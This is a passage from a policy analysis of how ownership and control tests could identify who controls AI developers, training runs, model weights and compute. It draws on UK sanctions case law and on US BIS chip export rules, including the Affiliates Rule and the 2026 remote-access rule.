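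The government kept the wording and published guidance. Under that guidance, Putin is not taken to control every Russian entity merely because he is president, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Ownership and control of Russian entities* (2025). The Foreign Office also does not generally treat sanctioned officials as controlling the public bodies they lead, according to *Ownership and control public officials and control guidance* from OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions.

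In 2025 another High Court judge had to decide whether bankruptcy trustees could pay money owed to National Bank Trust. He concluded that neither Putin nor the governor controlled it. In the Mints case the banks had conceded that Putin or the governor could influence National Bank Trust in significant respects, if power through office counted. This time the bank made no such concession. OFSI had also told the bank's lawyers that it didn't consider the bank to be under the control of Putin or the governor. The judge saw no evidence that Putin could take control without other people's consent, a breach of the law, or consequences that might deter him. Even so, he told the trustees to check again each time they considered a payment.

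Some of this disagreement was about law, because the first two courts read the same words differently. The rest was about evidence, so a clearer definition might not have removed it. Simmons & Simmons noted in May 2025 that the Supreme Court had not settled the point.

An AI ownership rule with the same wording could raise the same issue. Many governments can order companies to hand over technology in an emergency. Under the Court of Appeal's reading, a developer in such a country could arguably have to name its head of government as a controller. This might help officials who worry about state access to weights, but every developer from that country would give the same answer.

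#### Four kinds of control

In 2024 the judge in another case, *Hellard*, divided control into four kinds. His categories also work for AI companies.

| Kind of control | Meaning | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| De jure | A legal right to control the company now | A founder's shares carry most of the votes |
| Actual de facto | Decisive influence in practice, without a legal right | Directors follow a former owner's instructions |
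| Potential future de jure | A legal means of gaining control later | An investor's notes would convert into a majority of the votes |
| Potential future de facto | An ability to take control in practice, if the person wished | A supplier could dictate decisions by threatening to withdraw compute |

Simmons & Simmons conclude from the cases that courts will rarely find the fourth kind. They expect courts to look in particular for evidence that the person could act alone and without facing consequences they would be unlikely to accept. This narrow reading makes the test more predictable but excludes much of the hidden influence that the second condition was meant to catch.

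The government has not decided whether to change the rule. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (February 2026) acknowledged complaints that the test is uncertain and can produce conflicting interpretations. OFSI's summary of the 42 responses, *Ownership and control*, reports that hypothetical control came up most often with state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. Respondents disagreed about what to do, and firms must keep applying the existing test in the meantime.

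### Who controls OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

The three companies have very different governance, and a control test gives a useful answer for each.

| Company | Control test | At least 25% of the shares | At least 5% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft, and possibly the Foundation | Microsoft, the Foundation and any other large investor |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust and Founder LLC | Probably nobody | Amazon, Google and any other large investor |
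| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody | Zuckerberg and probably some large fund managers |

Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the operating company's directors, so it would meet the first British condition even if it owned no shares. Its stake of about 26% put it just above a 25% threshold. If OpenAI had increased its share count by slightly more than 4% by issuing new shares to other investors, the Foundation would have dropped below 25% but kept all its power over the board.

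Microsoft would have to be reported under a 25% threshold, but probably not under a control test unless its contracts let it block important decisions. Officials would also want to know who controls the Foundation. As a nonprofit, it has no shareholders, so the chain of control ends with its board, where no single director has a majority. The most useful answer would list the directors and explain how the Foundation chooses their successors.

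Anthropic appears to have two controllers, even under the more mechanical British condition. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors, and Founder LLC has most of the votes. The two could disagree, for example if shareholders voted for a merger that most of the board opposed. A form with space for only one controller would therefore leave out a body with real power.

Zuckerberg controls Meta with roughly 13% of its shares because most of his carry ten votes each, while ordinary investors' shares carry one. A person who held all the ten-vote shares could match everyone else's combined votes with one eleventh of the company's shares, about 9.1%. Zuckerberg would be covered by either a control test or a 25% threshold that counted votes. A 5% threshold that counted shares would probably also cover fund managers that hold Meta stock for millions of savers, although they can't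 outvote him even together.

A percentage threshold catches some holdings that a control test misses, mainly cloud companies' stakes in developers. Suppose a cloud company owns 14% of a developer through non-voting shares and has no seat on its board. The company would be reported under a 5% threshold but not under a control test, so a competition authority that wanted its name would not get it. The company might meet the control test if the investment agreement let it veto the developer's contracts with rival suppliers. The American list of powers includes deciding on significant contracts, and in the regulation's example, a 9% holder with important vetoes has control.

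### Control over training runs, weights and compute

The same approach can apply directly to assets. An official can ask who can start or stop Tarn Models' training run, who can move its weights, and who can cut off its compute, rather than who controls the company. Those who can do these things may not include any of Tarn's owners.

Authority and technical ability often belong to different people. Tarn's board has the authority to stop a training run, but its members probably can't log in to the cluster. An engineer with administrator access can stop the run in seconds but may not have permission. Officials need to know who has the authority if they want to send an order, and they need to know about everyone with access if they are worried about theft or sabotage.

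At SpaceX's Colossus site, Anthropic decides when to start and stop its own jobs, but the operator, xAI, can presumably switch off the machines. The Valor company that holds title to some of the chips probably can't intervene as long as its rent is paid.

Control over weights depends on access permissions and encryption keys. A host without the key can still delete the file or refuse access to it. If a developer requires two senior employees to approve any transfer, either can block a transfer but neither can make one alone, so they share control as two equal shareholders do.

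A government should be careful about asking for the names of engineers who can copy a frontier model's weights, because a full list would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The developer could instead report which companies have access, how many people at each one can copy the weights, and the job title of whoever can authorise a transfer.

Large developers should already know who is authorized to transfer their unreleased model weights. An act of the New York State Legislature requires them to publish a description of how they protect those weights from unauthorized transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders, and they can't do that properly without deciding who is authorized.

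### Whether a cloud supplier is a controller

A cloud company that can cut off a developer's compute has power over that developer, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that power counts as control.

The argument for naming compute supply as a form of control is that a frontier developer can't train or serve models without compute. SpaceX can end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. If a developer needed a year to replace that much capacity, its supplier could demand concessions for staying, for example early access to a model or a promise not to release one that competes with the supplier's own. Governments worried about foreign influence would be unwise to ignore a foreign supplier just because it owns no shares. The American definition of control covers contractual arrangements and "other means", and the British one covers power "by whatever means".

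The counterargument is that stopping a company from working is different from running it. If the power to shut down operations were enough for control, the electricity company would control the developer too. The American list refers to the termination of significant contracts "by the entity", here the developer, so a supplier that ends its own contract isn't making a decision for its customer. The reasoning in the English cases also supports this view, because SpaceX would lose $1.25 billion a month if it cut Anthropic off and found no other tenant.

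The second argument fits existing law better. Calling every important supplier a controller would also make it an affiliate under laws like New York's, with odd effects on the revenue test. But officials do need the information that the first argument is concerned with. They can get it without classing suppliers as controllers, by requiring a developer to list its main compute suppliers, the share of its compute that each provides, and how quickly each can withdraw it. A supplier that provides 80% of a developer's compute and can withdraw it on 30 days' notice deserves attention, while one that provides 10% under a five-year contract probably doesn't.

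### The case for control tests, and the objections

The argument for a control test is that governments mostly want to know who can direct a developer or cluster, which an ownership percentage shows only indirectly. A control test is also harder to evade by splitting a stake among associates, because the owner keeps the same power if they still obey. HM Treasury defends its broad test on these grounds, as a way to reach people who hide behind trusts, proxies and long ownership chains.

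Legal cost is a serious objection to control tests in sanctions law. According to OFSI, firms say their costs rise when they have to judge control from limited information. They pay for extra research and outside lawyers, and refer more decisions to senior staff. Some turn away lawful customers, because the government can penalise firms for sanctions breaches they had no reason to suspect.

Much of this cost would not carry over to AI reporting. A bank has to investigate strangers who may not cooperate, while a developer would mainly describe its own charter, investment agreements and supply contracts. AI reporting would also have only a handful of filers. The cost would rise if the developer had to work out who controls each of its investors, because it would then have to investigate outsiders, as a bank does.

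The National Bank Trust rulings support the second objection, that a control test gives inconsistent results. A mistake in a register does less harm than a mistaken asset freeze, so officials could tolerate more doubtful names. They would still have trouble comparing filings if one developer reported a 9% investor with vetoes and another left out an investor with identical rights. Worked examples like the American ones would help with common arrangements, but less with informal influence, where lawyers may agree on the test and disagree about the facts.

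The hardest objection to a control test is that, under an AI reporting rule, the developer would apply it to itself. In American foreign-investment review, government officials apply the test. In British sanctions law, banks and other outside firms usually have to, and they risk a penalty if they miss something. But a developer with a secret backer would have the strongest reason to decide that nobody controls it, and an official who saw only that conclusion couldn't tell whether it was honest. A false percentage is easier to catch because the official can compare it with the share register.

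A government could reduce this problem by asking developers for facts and having officials decide who has control, as CFIUS does. Developers would list everyone who can appoint a director, veto a major decision or take assets after a default, and attach the agreements that grant those rights. Officials would still depend on developers to disclose every agreement, and the filings may miss an investor who gives orders by telephone without a written agreement.

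## Ownership tests in United States chip export rules

United States export law requires a company that ships AI chips abroad to find out who owns its customer, and sometimes who owns its customer's customers, before the chips leave. Unlike a developer under a self-reported control test, the buyer therefore doesn't judge its own ownership. But the seller is an outsider and may know much less than the buyer does.

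The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has written two ownership tests in the past fifteen months. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 depends on the combined share of a company that blacklisted companies own. The remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

### The Affiliates Rule

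BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to send them controlled goods. Before the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS had listed those too. A listed company could therefore buy through a new subsidiary until BIS noticed and listed it.

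The rule, published in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. It counts ownership the way the Treasury does for sanctions. If one listed company owns 30% of a cloud firm and an unrelated listed company owns 20%, the cloud firm is restricted, and so is any company it half owns. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* notes that the rule also covers companies owned by parties on a separate list of military buyers and by some people under Treasury sanctions.

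In BIS's example, one owner holds 35% of a company and another holds 15%. The 35% owner faces the harshest terms: everything requires a licence, and the presumption is that BIS will refuse it. The 15% owner faces milder terms. The company is subject to the harsher terms, and would be even if the owners swapped stakes.

The restrictions depend on ownership share, regardless of control. A listed company that owns exactly 50% of a business triggers the full restrictions even if it has no say in running it, while one that owns 49% and picks the board does not. A large minority stake or a shared director is only a "red flag" that the seller must look into before shipping. BIS can still list a business by name when listed companies own less than 50% of it, and it invited comments on whether to lower the threshold. It chose 50% because exporters already apply that threshold under Treasury sanctions,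 and a different one would have meant extra work.

A seller that knows a listed party owns part of a buyer must find out how much it owns, apply for a licence or qualify for one of the few exceptions. The application must name the listed owners, describe how the seller tried to determine their share and explain why it couldn't. If BIS then establishes that listed parties own less than half of the buyer, it returns the application and tells the seller that no licence is needed. New York's rule for developers has no comparable provision for stakes of unknown size.

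This duty starts only when the seller has found a listed owner. If a listed company holds its stake through a nominee, as Ms Ruiz does through Brook Nominees in the Northgate example, the seller may see no warning sign. The seller is still liable, because BIS can penalise an unlicensed export without proving fault.

BIS expected about 170 more licence applications a year from companies tied to the Entity List and about 30 from those tied to the military list, not counting the time spent searching. It admitted that checking ownership takes longer than checking names, especially when the owner is private, and that its public screening list would no longer show every restricted company. BIS argued that exporters should already be doing this search for the Treasury and can buy the results from screening firms. That argument is fair for a large chip maker but weaker for a small distributor that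 has never needed more than a name check.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. The suspension was originally due to end on 9 November 2026 but now runs through 10 January 2027. Until then, the Entity List restrictions again apply to a listed company's separate subsidiaries only if BIS has named them.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because a separate control already restricts chip sales to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, whether or not the company is on a list. The rule would mainly extend the restrictions to joint ventures in which several listed companies together own half but none is the parent.

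### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around limits on chip shipments. "Super intelligence" is the government's current term for advanced AI. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

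Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the seller knows that the data centre is providing, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to covered companies. A seller also counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application case by case.

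#### How much computing power triggers it

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to National Law Review. Commerce's 2024 draft, on its strictest reading, would have required a report only for a cluster of about 50,000 H100s, roughly 66 times as many. At 16-bit precision and full speed, 758 H100s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers many customers who are far from training a frontier model.

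The count depends on how much power covered companies receive, not on the data centre's size. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay under the limit, while one with 800 could not rent all of them to Chinese customers. Separate customers appear to count together, so two unrelated Chinese companies renting 400 chips each would exceed the limit.

#### Linked sites and indirect access

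The threshold applies to the combined total across "linked data centres", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites networked to work as a single pool. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 500 H100s at a site in Malaysia and another 500 at a site in Indonesia. Neither site crosses the threshold if they run independently, but if the operator moves jobs between them as needed, the total is 1,000 and its suppliers need a licence.

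A digital link alone can be enough for officials to count several data centres as one, and large cloud companies routinely balance work across many sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether their sites could be counted together, and to consider keeping covered customers' computing separate from everyone else's. But the count applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so one Chinese customer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators.

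Computing power also counts if it reaches a covered company through an intermediary. If a Thai reseller rents 1,000 H100s and passes the capacity on to a Chinese developer, all 1,000 count. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's commentary also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains AI models for a covered company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Read literally, this could include a Singaporean developer that trains a model on rented chips and then sells it to a Chinese bank, so the data centre's chip supplier would have to find out about the bank.

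#### Changes after the sale

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies to anyone who has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. If an operator signs a large Chinese customer two years after its chips arrive, it needs a licence even though the chips stay where they are, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country. The original seller must warn the buyer about this at the time of sale.

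A takeover could also trigger a licence requirement. If a Chinese group bought a Singaporean company that was already renting 2,000 H100s, that company would gain a covered parent, and the operator would need a licence to keep serving it. Commerce's 2024 draft would have missed such a takeover.

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "significant" here, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. The rule also doesn't identify the ban that such a licence would lift, so an operator that shipped and imported nothing may be unsure what it needs permission to do.

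#### What the rule leaves out

Data centres in the United States are outside the rule, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent capacity in Virginia without the data centre's supplier needing a licence, which the supplier would need if the same capacity were in Malaysia. The rule also exempts computing that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays, as long as BIS receives a report.

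### What counts as an ultimate parent

The licence test sets no ownership percentage. It depends on the terms "headquartered" and "ultimate parent", and it is unclear whether "ultimate parent" has a fixed legal meaning. The phrase also appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an earlier attempt to control AI exports. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) paraphrases the test as covering companies "ultimately owned by" a company in a listed country, which suggests a chain of shareholdings. Holland & Knight reads a note in the rule as extending "ultimate parent" to include control.

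Under the note, a seller is expected to get the data centre's own customer checks to show that the seller had no knowledge of a restricted use. Those checks must cover whether any customer is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a listed country. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. According to National Law Review, BIS added the ownership check to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

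The check is much wider than the licence test. It includes control, it seems to include individuals as well as companies, and its quoted wording sets no minimum stake. Someone in Shanghai who holds 3% of a Singaporean start-up is an owner of the company but not its parent.

A seller can therefore know who controls a buyer and still not know whether the sale needs a licence. Suppose the check shows that a man in Beijing owns no shares in a Singaporean company but runs it under a contract. The seller needs a licence if control makes him the company's parent, but it isn't clear whether an individual can be a parent with a headquarters. A cautious seller would apply anyway. BIS could remove most of the doubt by defining "parent" and adding a few worked examples, as the regulation on foreign investment does.

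### Three customers under both rules

Suppose three invented companies each want to rent 2,000 H100s, about 32 million TPP, from a data centre in Thailand.

- **Merbau Cloud** has its headquarters in Malaysia. A Chinese company on the Entity List owns 49% of it and can appoint most of its directors. Many small Malaysian investors own the rest.
- **Selat Labs** belongs entirely to thousands of investors in China. None is on a list, and none owns more than 2%. Its managers and headquarters are in Singapore.
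- **Calder Systems** is a Californian company. A listed Chinese company owns all of it.

| Customer | Affiliates Rule, when in force | Remote-access licence | What the customer check should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merbau | Not restricted, but a red flag | Needed if control makes the Chinese company its parent | The 49% stake and the right to pick directors |
| Selat | Not restricted | Apparently not needed | Chinese owners, if small stakes count |
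| Calder | Not covered, because it is American | Needed | A Chinese parent |

The Affiliates Rule produces a clear result for Merbau, but it doesn't account for who runs the company. If the Chinese company owned one more percentage point, the result would reverse, even though its power over the board would be the same. The remote-access rule could produce a better result, but only if BIS interprets "ultimate parent" broadly. In the meantime, the customer check must at least include Merbau's 49% owner.

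Neither rule restricts Selat, even though everyone who profits from it is in China. That is probably right if officials only want to know who directs the company, because no investor is large enough to direct it. It is less satisfactory if Selat moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore last year but most of its engineers stayed in Shanghai. The customer check might reveal this, but the seller would then have to decide whether "headquartered" refers to where the managers work or where most of the work is done, and it could make an honest mistake.

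The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies, so it does not cover Calder, a wholly owned American subsidiary. The remote-access rule covers Calder because of its parent, but only when Calder uses a data centre abroad. If it rented the same 2,000 chips in Virginia, neither rule would apply, and officials would need another source to learn who owned it. New York would have the parent's name only if Calder counted as a large frontier developer there.

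### Monthly reports on five countries

The November rule also created something closer to an ownership register. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS thinks goods sent there are more likely than usual to reach prohibited users. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for buyers approved in advance.

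In the five countries, no licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files a monthly report. The report is due on the first business day of the next month (National Law Review, 2026). For each transaction, it lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

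This information is in some ways more useful than what New York will collect from developers, because it links an owner to a number of chips in a particular country and comes every month instead of every two years. It doesn't name lenders or shareholders below the parent, so a report on chips for an American company's Malaysian site would omit an investment fund that had financed the chips.

The reports also cover the buyers that worry officials least, such as American cloud companies, which will appear in them every month. Suppliers to a Singaporean company with unknown backers must apply for a licence instead, so BIS will see that company's owners only in individual applications. To get a full picture of who holds large numbers of chips in Malaysia, an official would have to combine the reports with the licence applications, then add the chips that arrived before November 2026.

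As law firms summarise the exemption, a company can qualify by having its headquarters in the United States, even if its owner is foreign. Calder is headquartered in California, so it appears to qualify even though its parent is a listed Chinese company. Other controls would still apply, including the one on sales to companies with Chinese parents.

### The Megaspeed case

The case most closely associated with the new rule involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed uses chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, to provide computing power to Chinese companies. It also reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of American export controls.

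Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive days before the rule came out, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press. The resignation doesn't establish that he or the company broke the law. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

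Renting chips to Chinese companies and shipping chips to China are different activities, and different checks would reveal them.

| Check | What it could have revealed about Megaspeed |
|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | Restricted owners, if listed companies held at least half |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | A parent in China, if it had one |
| Customer check under the remote-access rule | Its Chinese customers and how much computing power they used |
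| Licence for chips sent to Singapore or Malaysia | Whatever BIS chose to ask before shipment |
| Any of these | Little about whether chips had been moved to China |

The Affiliates Rule would have helped least, unless a listed company was a large shareholder, because the rule depends on ownership percentage and not on the chief executive's nationality. The customer check would have been the most direct way to learn about the rentals. A chip supplier would have had to ask for Megaspeed's customer information before the next shipment, and a refusal would have counted against the sale.

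The new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia would have given officials their earliest chance to ask questions, even if Megaspeed's owners and customers had all looked harmless on paper. None of these checks shows where a chip is. If chips did leave for China, an accurate list of owners and customers would probably not have revealed it, and someone would have had to count the machines on site.

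### The control on model weights that BIS withdrew

The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued in the last days of the Biden administration. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences for chips worldwide, with exceptions. One exception let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, more than twice the new threshold, although that limit applied to shipments and the new threshold applies to access.

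In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights was therefore never applied, and it has not been in the regulations since 19 November 2026.

Since its removal, the export rules have treated chips and model weights very differently. A supplier needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre in Malaysia that will rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary. The rules no longer have a specific control requiring a developer to get a licence before sending that subsidiary a finished model, even though the model may be more valuable than the rented chips. The developer therefore has less reason to find out who the subsidiary's parent is.

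BIS's reading of indirect access narrows this gap a little. If a developer trains models on rented chips abroad and then provides those models to a Chinese company, its use of the chips may count towards the threshold. But this reading covers the developer only through its data centre, and it doesn't cover a developer that trains in the United States.

### Whether BIS had the authority

Export law plainly lets BIS control chips, but it is less clear whether BIS can also control the service of renting them out. For years BIS advised that its rules did not cover cloud computing because "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology", as quoted by WilmerHale. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. The House passed the bill, according to the Associated Press, but it has not become law.

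Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new power if it already had one. It may have done so because agencies sometimes support bills confirming powers they believe they have, to avoid a lawsuit. BIS can also argue that it is regulating chips by end use, as it has done with other goods, and that a data centre's rental business is the end use.

That argument works best for new sales. A supplier that ships a rack to Malaysia is exporting it, and BIS can make the licence depend on who will use the rack. The argument is much weaker for an operator whose chips have been in the same building since 2024. The operator exports nothing when it signs a new customer, and calling the contract a transfer within the country stretches the ordinary meaning of "transfer".

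Since October 2023, BIS rules have restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now maintains that this always included exports to a data centre outside China if a Chinese company was its main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It has told companies to disclose their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review notes that the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing.

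That 50% is a share of use, not ownership. A customer can reach it without reaching the 12 million TPP threshold, or the reverse, so an operator has to check both. A Chinese company that rents 400 of a small data centre's 600 H100s is its main user but receives only about 6 million TPP. One that rents 4,000 of 20,000 H100s receives about 63 million TPP but uses only 20% of the chips.

A court ruling against BIS on remote access would not necessarily stop Commerce from collecting customer names. Commerce based its 2024 reporting proposal partly on a different law, the Defense Production Act, and asking an operator who its customers are is a smaller step than forbidding it to serve them.

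### Objections from industry

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, and law firms have already described likely complaints. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. For example, a reseller in Thailand may have promised its own clients confidentiality. An operator could lose its next delivery of chips if it didn't ask for the clients' names, but asking could mean requesting that the reseller break a contract.

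The low threshold makes this worse because it applies to data centres with only a few hundred chips' worth of Chinese business as well as to large ones. A large cloud company can build a system for tracing ownership and spread the cost over many customers, but a small operator with one Chinese client might find it cheaper to drop the client. That would reduce the risk of misuse but also turn away lawful business. Raising the threshold would spare many small operators, but BIS would learn less about customers who split their rentals among them.

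American cloud companies get no general exemption from the data centre control. WilmerHale notes that it also covers their foreign sites, although chips for sites in the five named countries may qualify for the monthly reports. An American operator is unlikely to smuggle its own chips into China but may well rent them to a Chinese customer. It is therefore defensible for BIS to treat these companies as trustworthy in one part of the rule and not in the other, although they might object to the difference.

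Another problem for a government that wants to build a register is that data centres give the information from customer checks to their chip suppliers, which keep it in case BIS asks. Some suppliers have a commercial interest in this information. Nvidia, for example, sells chips and also invests in companies that use them. If data centres sent their customers' ownership details directly to BIS, suppliers would only need to know whether a shipment could go ahead, and officials could compare filings from different data centres to find a customer renting from several at once.

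## Rules that deliberately cover too many parties

A government might deliberately choose a trigger as low as the remote-access rule's 758 H100s so that it misses fewer of the customers it cares about, and then sort through the names it collects. It can likewise ask for more owners' names than it needs.

### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases its purpose doesn't require, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases its purpose does require. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy diners. The ban keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but allows a noisy animal of another species.

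Both errors arise because the rule's writer uses a feature that is easy to check, such as species, in place of what matters, such as annoyance. A 25% ownership threshold is the same kind of substitute, and it can produce both errors in one company. In the pyramid described earlier, it covers a powerless investor in Base and misses Mr Osei, who directs the company.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, such as "name anyone with significant influence", which leave the details for filers, officials and courts to work out case by case. A standard can in principle fit its purpose exactly. It is also easy to write, because nobody has to decide the hard cases in advance, but filers then pay lawyers to predict how officials will read it. A rule usually costs less overall when millions of people will apply it to similar facts, but a standard may cost less when a few dozen companies with unusual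 structures will apply it. This is a point in favour of control tests for frontier AI, although a filer with something to hide can exploit their vagueness.

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treats the precision of a law as an economic choice, made by comparing the costs of more and less precise versions. The same approach works for an ownership register.

### The trade-off as a sum

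A government choosing between reporting rules can try to minimise this total:

**(filings × cost per filing) + (relevant owners missed × harm of missing each)**

An over-inclusive rule raises the first part of the sum, and an under-inclusive rule raises the second. The cost per filing should include the time officials spend reading it. Three rules, invented along with their numbers, illustrate the calculation.

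- **The narrow rule** covers clusters above 50,000 H100s and asks for owners with 25% or more. It produces 100 filings a year at $50,000 each and misses four relevant owners.
- **The deep rule** keeps that size trigger but asks for owners with 5% or more and for every company in the ownership chain. There are still 100 filings, but each costs $80,000, and the rule misses two relevant owners.
- **The wide rule** asks the same questions as the deep rule but starts at 1,000 H100s. It produces 5,000 filings, at an average of only $10,000 because most of the new filers are small, and misses one relevant owner.

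| Rule | Cost of filings | Total if each miss costs $1 million | Total if each miss costs $10 million | Total if each miss costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $5 million | **$9 million** | $45 million | $405 million |
| Deep | $8 million | $10 million | **$28 million** | $208 million |
| Wide | $50 million | $51 million | $60 million | **$150 million** |

Each rule is the cheapest in one column, so the best choice depends on the expected harm of missing an owner. The narrow rule is best if that harm is below $1.5 million, the deep rule between $1.5 million and $42 million, and the wide rule above that. If a missed owner has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage that a filing would have prevented, the expected harm is $10 million and the deep rule is best. If the chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $100 million and the wide rule is best. No one has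 the data to tell those two chances apart.

The estimate that the wide rule misses only one owner also assumes that officials read 5,000 filings as carefully as they would read 100, and this assumption matters almost as much. If the volume makes them overlook one owner they would otherwise have noticed, the wide rule misses two, the same as the deep rule, and costs $42 million more no matter how large the harm is.

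Officials could reduce both problems by sorting filers in two stages. Suppose the 5,000 filers each complete a short form that costs $1,000, and officials then ask 200 of them for full filings that cost $50,000 each. The total cost falls from $50 million to $15 million, and the wide rule becomes better than the deep rule once a miss costs more than $7 million. This works only if the short form contains enough information to pick the right 200.

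The European Union uses a similar approach for chemicals. According to McKernon and colleagues, its REACH regulation requires suppliers to register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and substances of high concern then need special authorisation. Even registration is demanding, because suppliers must submit safety and toxicology data for every substance.

### Four ways to widen an ownership rule

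The simplest way to cover more owners is to lower the threshold. At 1%, a company could have to name up to 100 direct holders on each measure of ownership. Most would be funds or employees with no say in the company, although a competition authority might use the reports to find an investor that holds 1% of several rival developers.

A government could instead ask for every link in the ownership chain, whatever the percentages. Base would have to name Middle, Top and Mr Osei, which would solve the pyramid problem. But the list grows quickly when ownership branches. If a company has five owners, each of those has five, and each of those has five more, the filing would contain 155 names. A government could keep most of the benefit by asking only for the largest owner at each level, along with anyone who can outvote or remove that owner's directors.

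A third version covers every party with any right in the asset. For the chips that xAI leases at Colossus 2, it would cover the Valor company that holds title, the fund behind it, the lenders, the xAI subsidiary, SpaceX as guarantor, and any developer renting time on those chips. It would reveal relationships that no shareholder list contains. Lenders may sell the debt to one another without telling the borrower, so it would be more practical to ask only for the agent that acts for them.

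A US database of organisations that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins is a precedent for listing people by access instead of ownership. McKernon and colleagues note that these organisations must disclose who has access to the material, and that officials run background checks on key individuals. The programme can require this much because it applies only to a specific list of substances.

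The fourth way is to lower the size trigger. Only this catches an owner who has split a project into clusters just below the old trigger. It is also usually the most expensive way, because it adds new filers, many of them with no compliance staff, while the first three add names to filings that companies already have to make.

### Low size triggers in practice

Several governments collect, or plan to collect, information from fairly small data centres, mostly for reasons unrelated to who controls frontier AI. The table below compares triggers based on electricity with those based on chips by assuming that each H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server.

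| Rule or proposal | Size trigger | Approximate number of H100s | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, 2025 | 16 H100s | 16 | Preventing the development of superintelligence |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts | 385 | Energy efficiency |
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | 12 million TPP | 758 | Export control |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in 2025 | 1 megawatt, or 10 for a company's own use | 770, or 7,700 | Cyber security |
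| US Commerce Department draft, 2024 | 10^20 operations a second | 50,000 | Survey of the defence industry |

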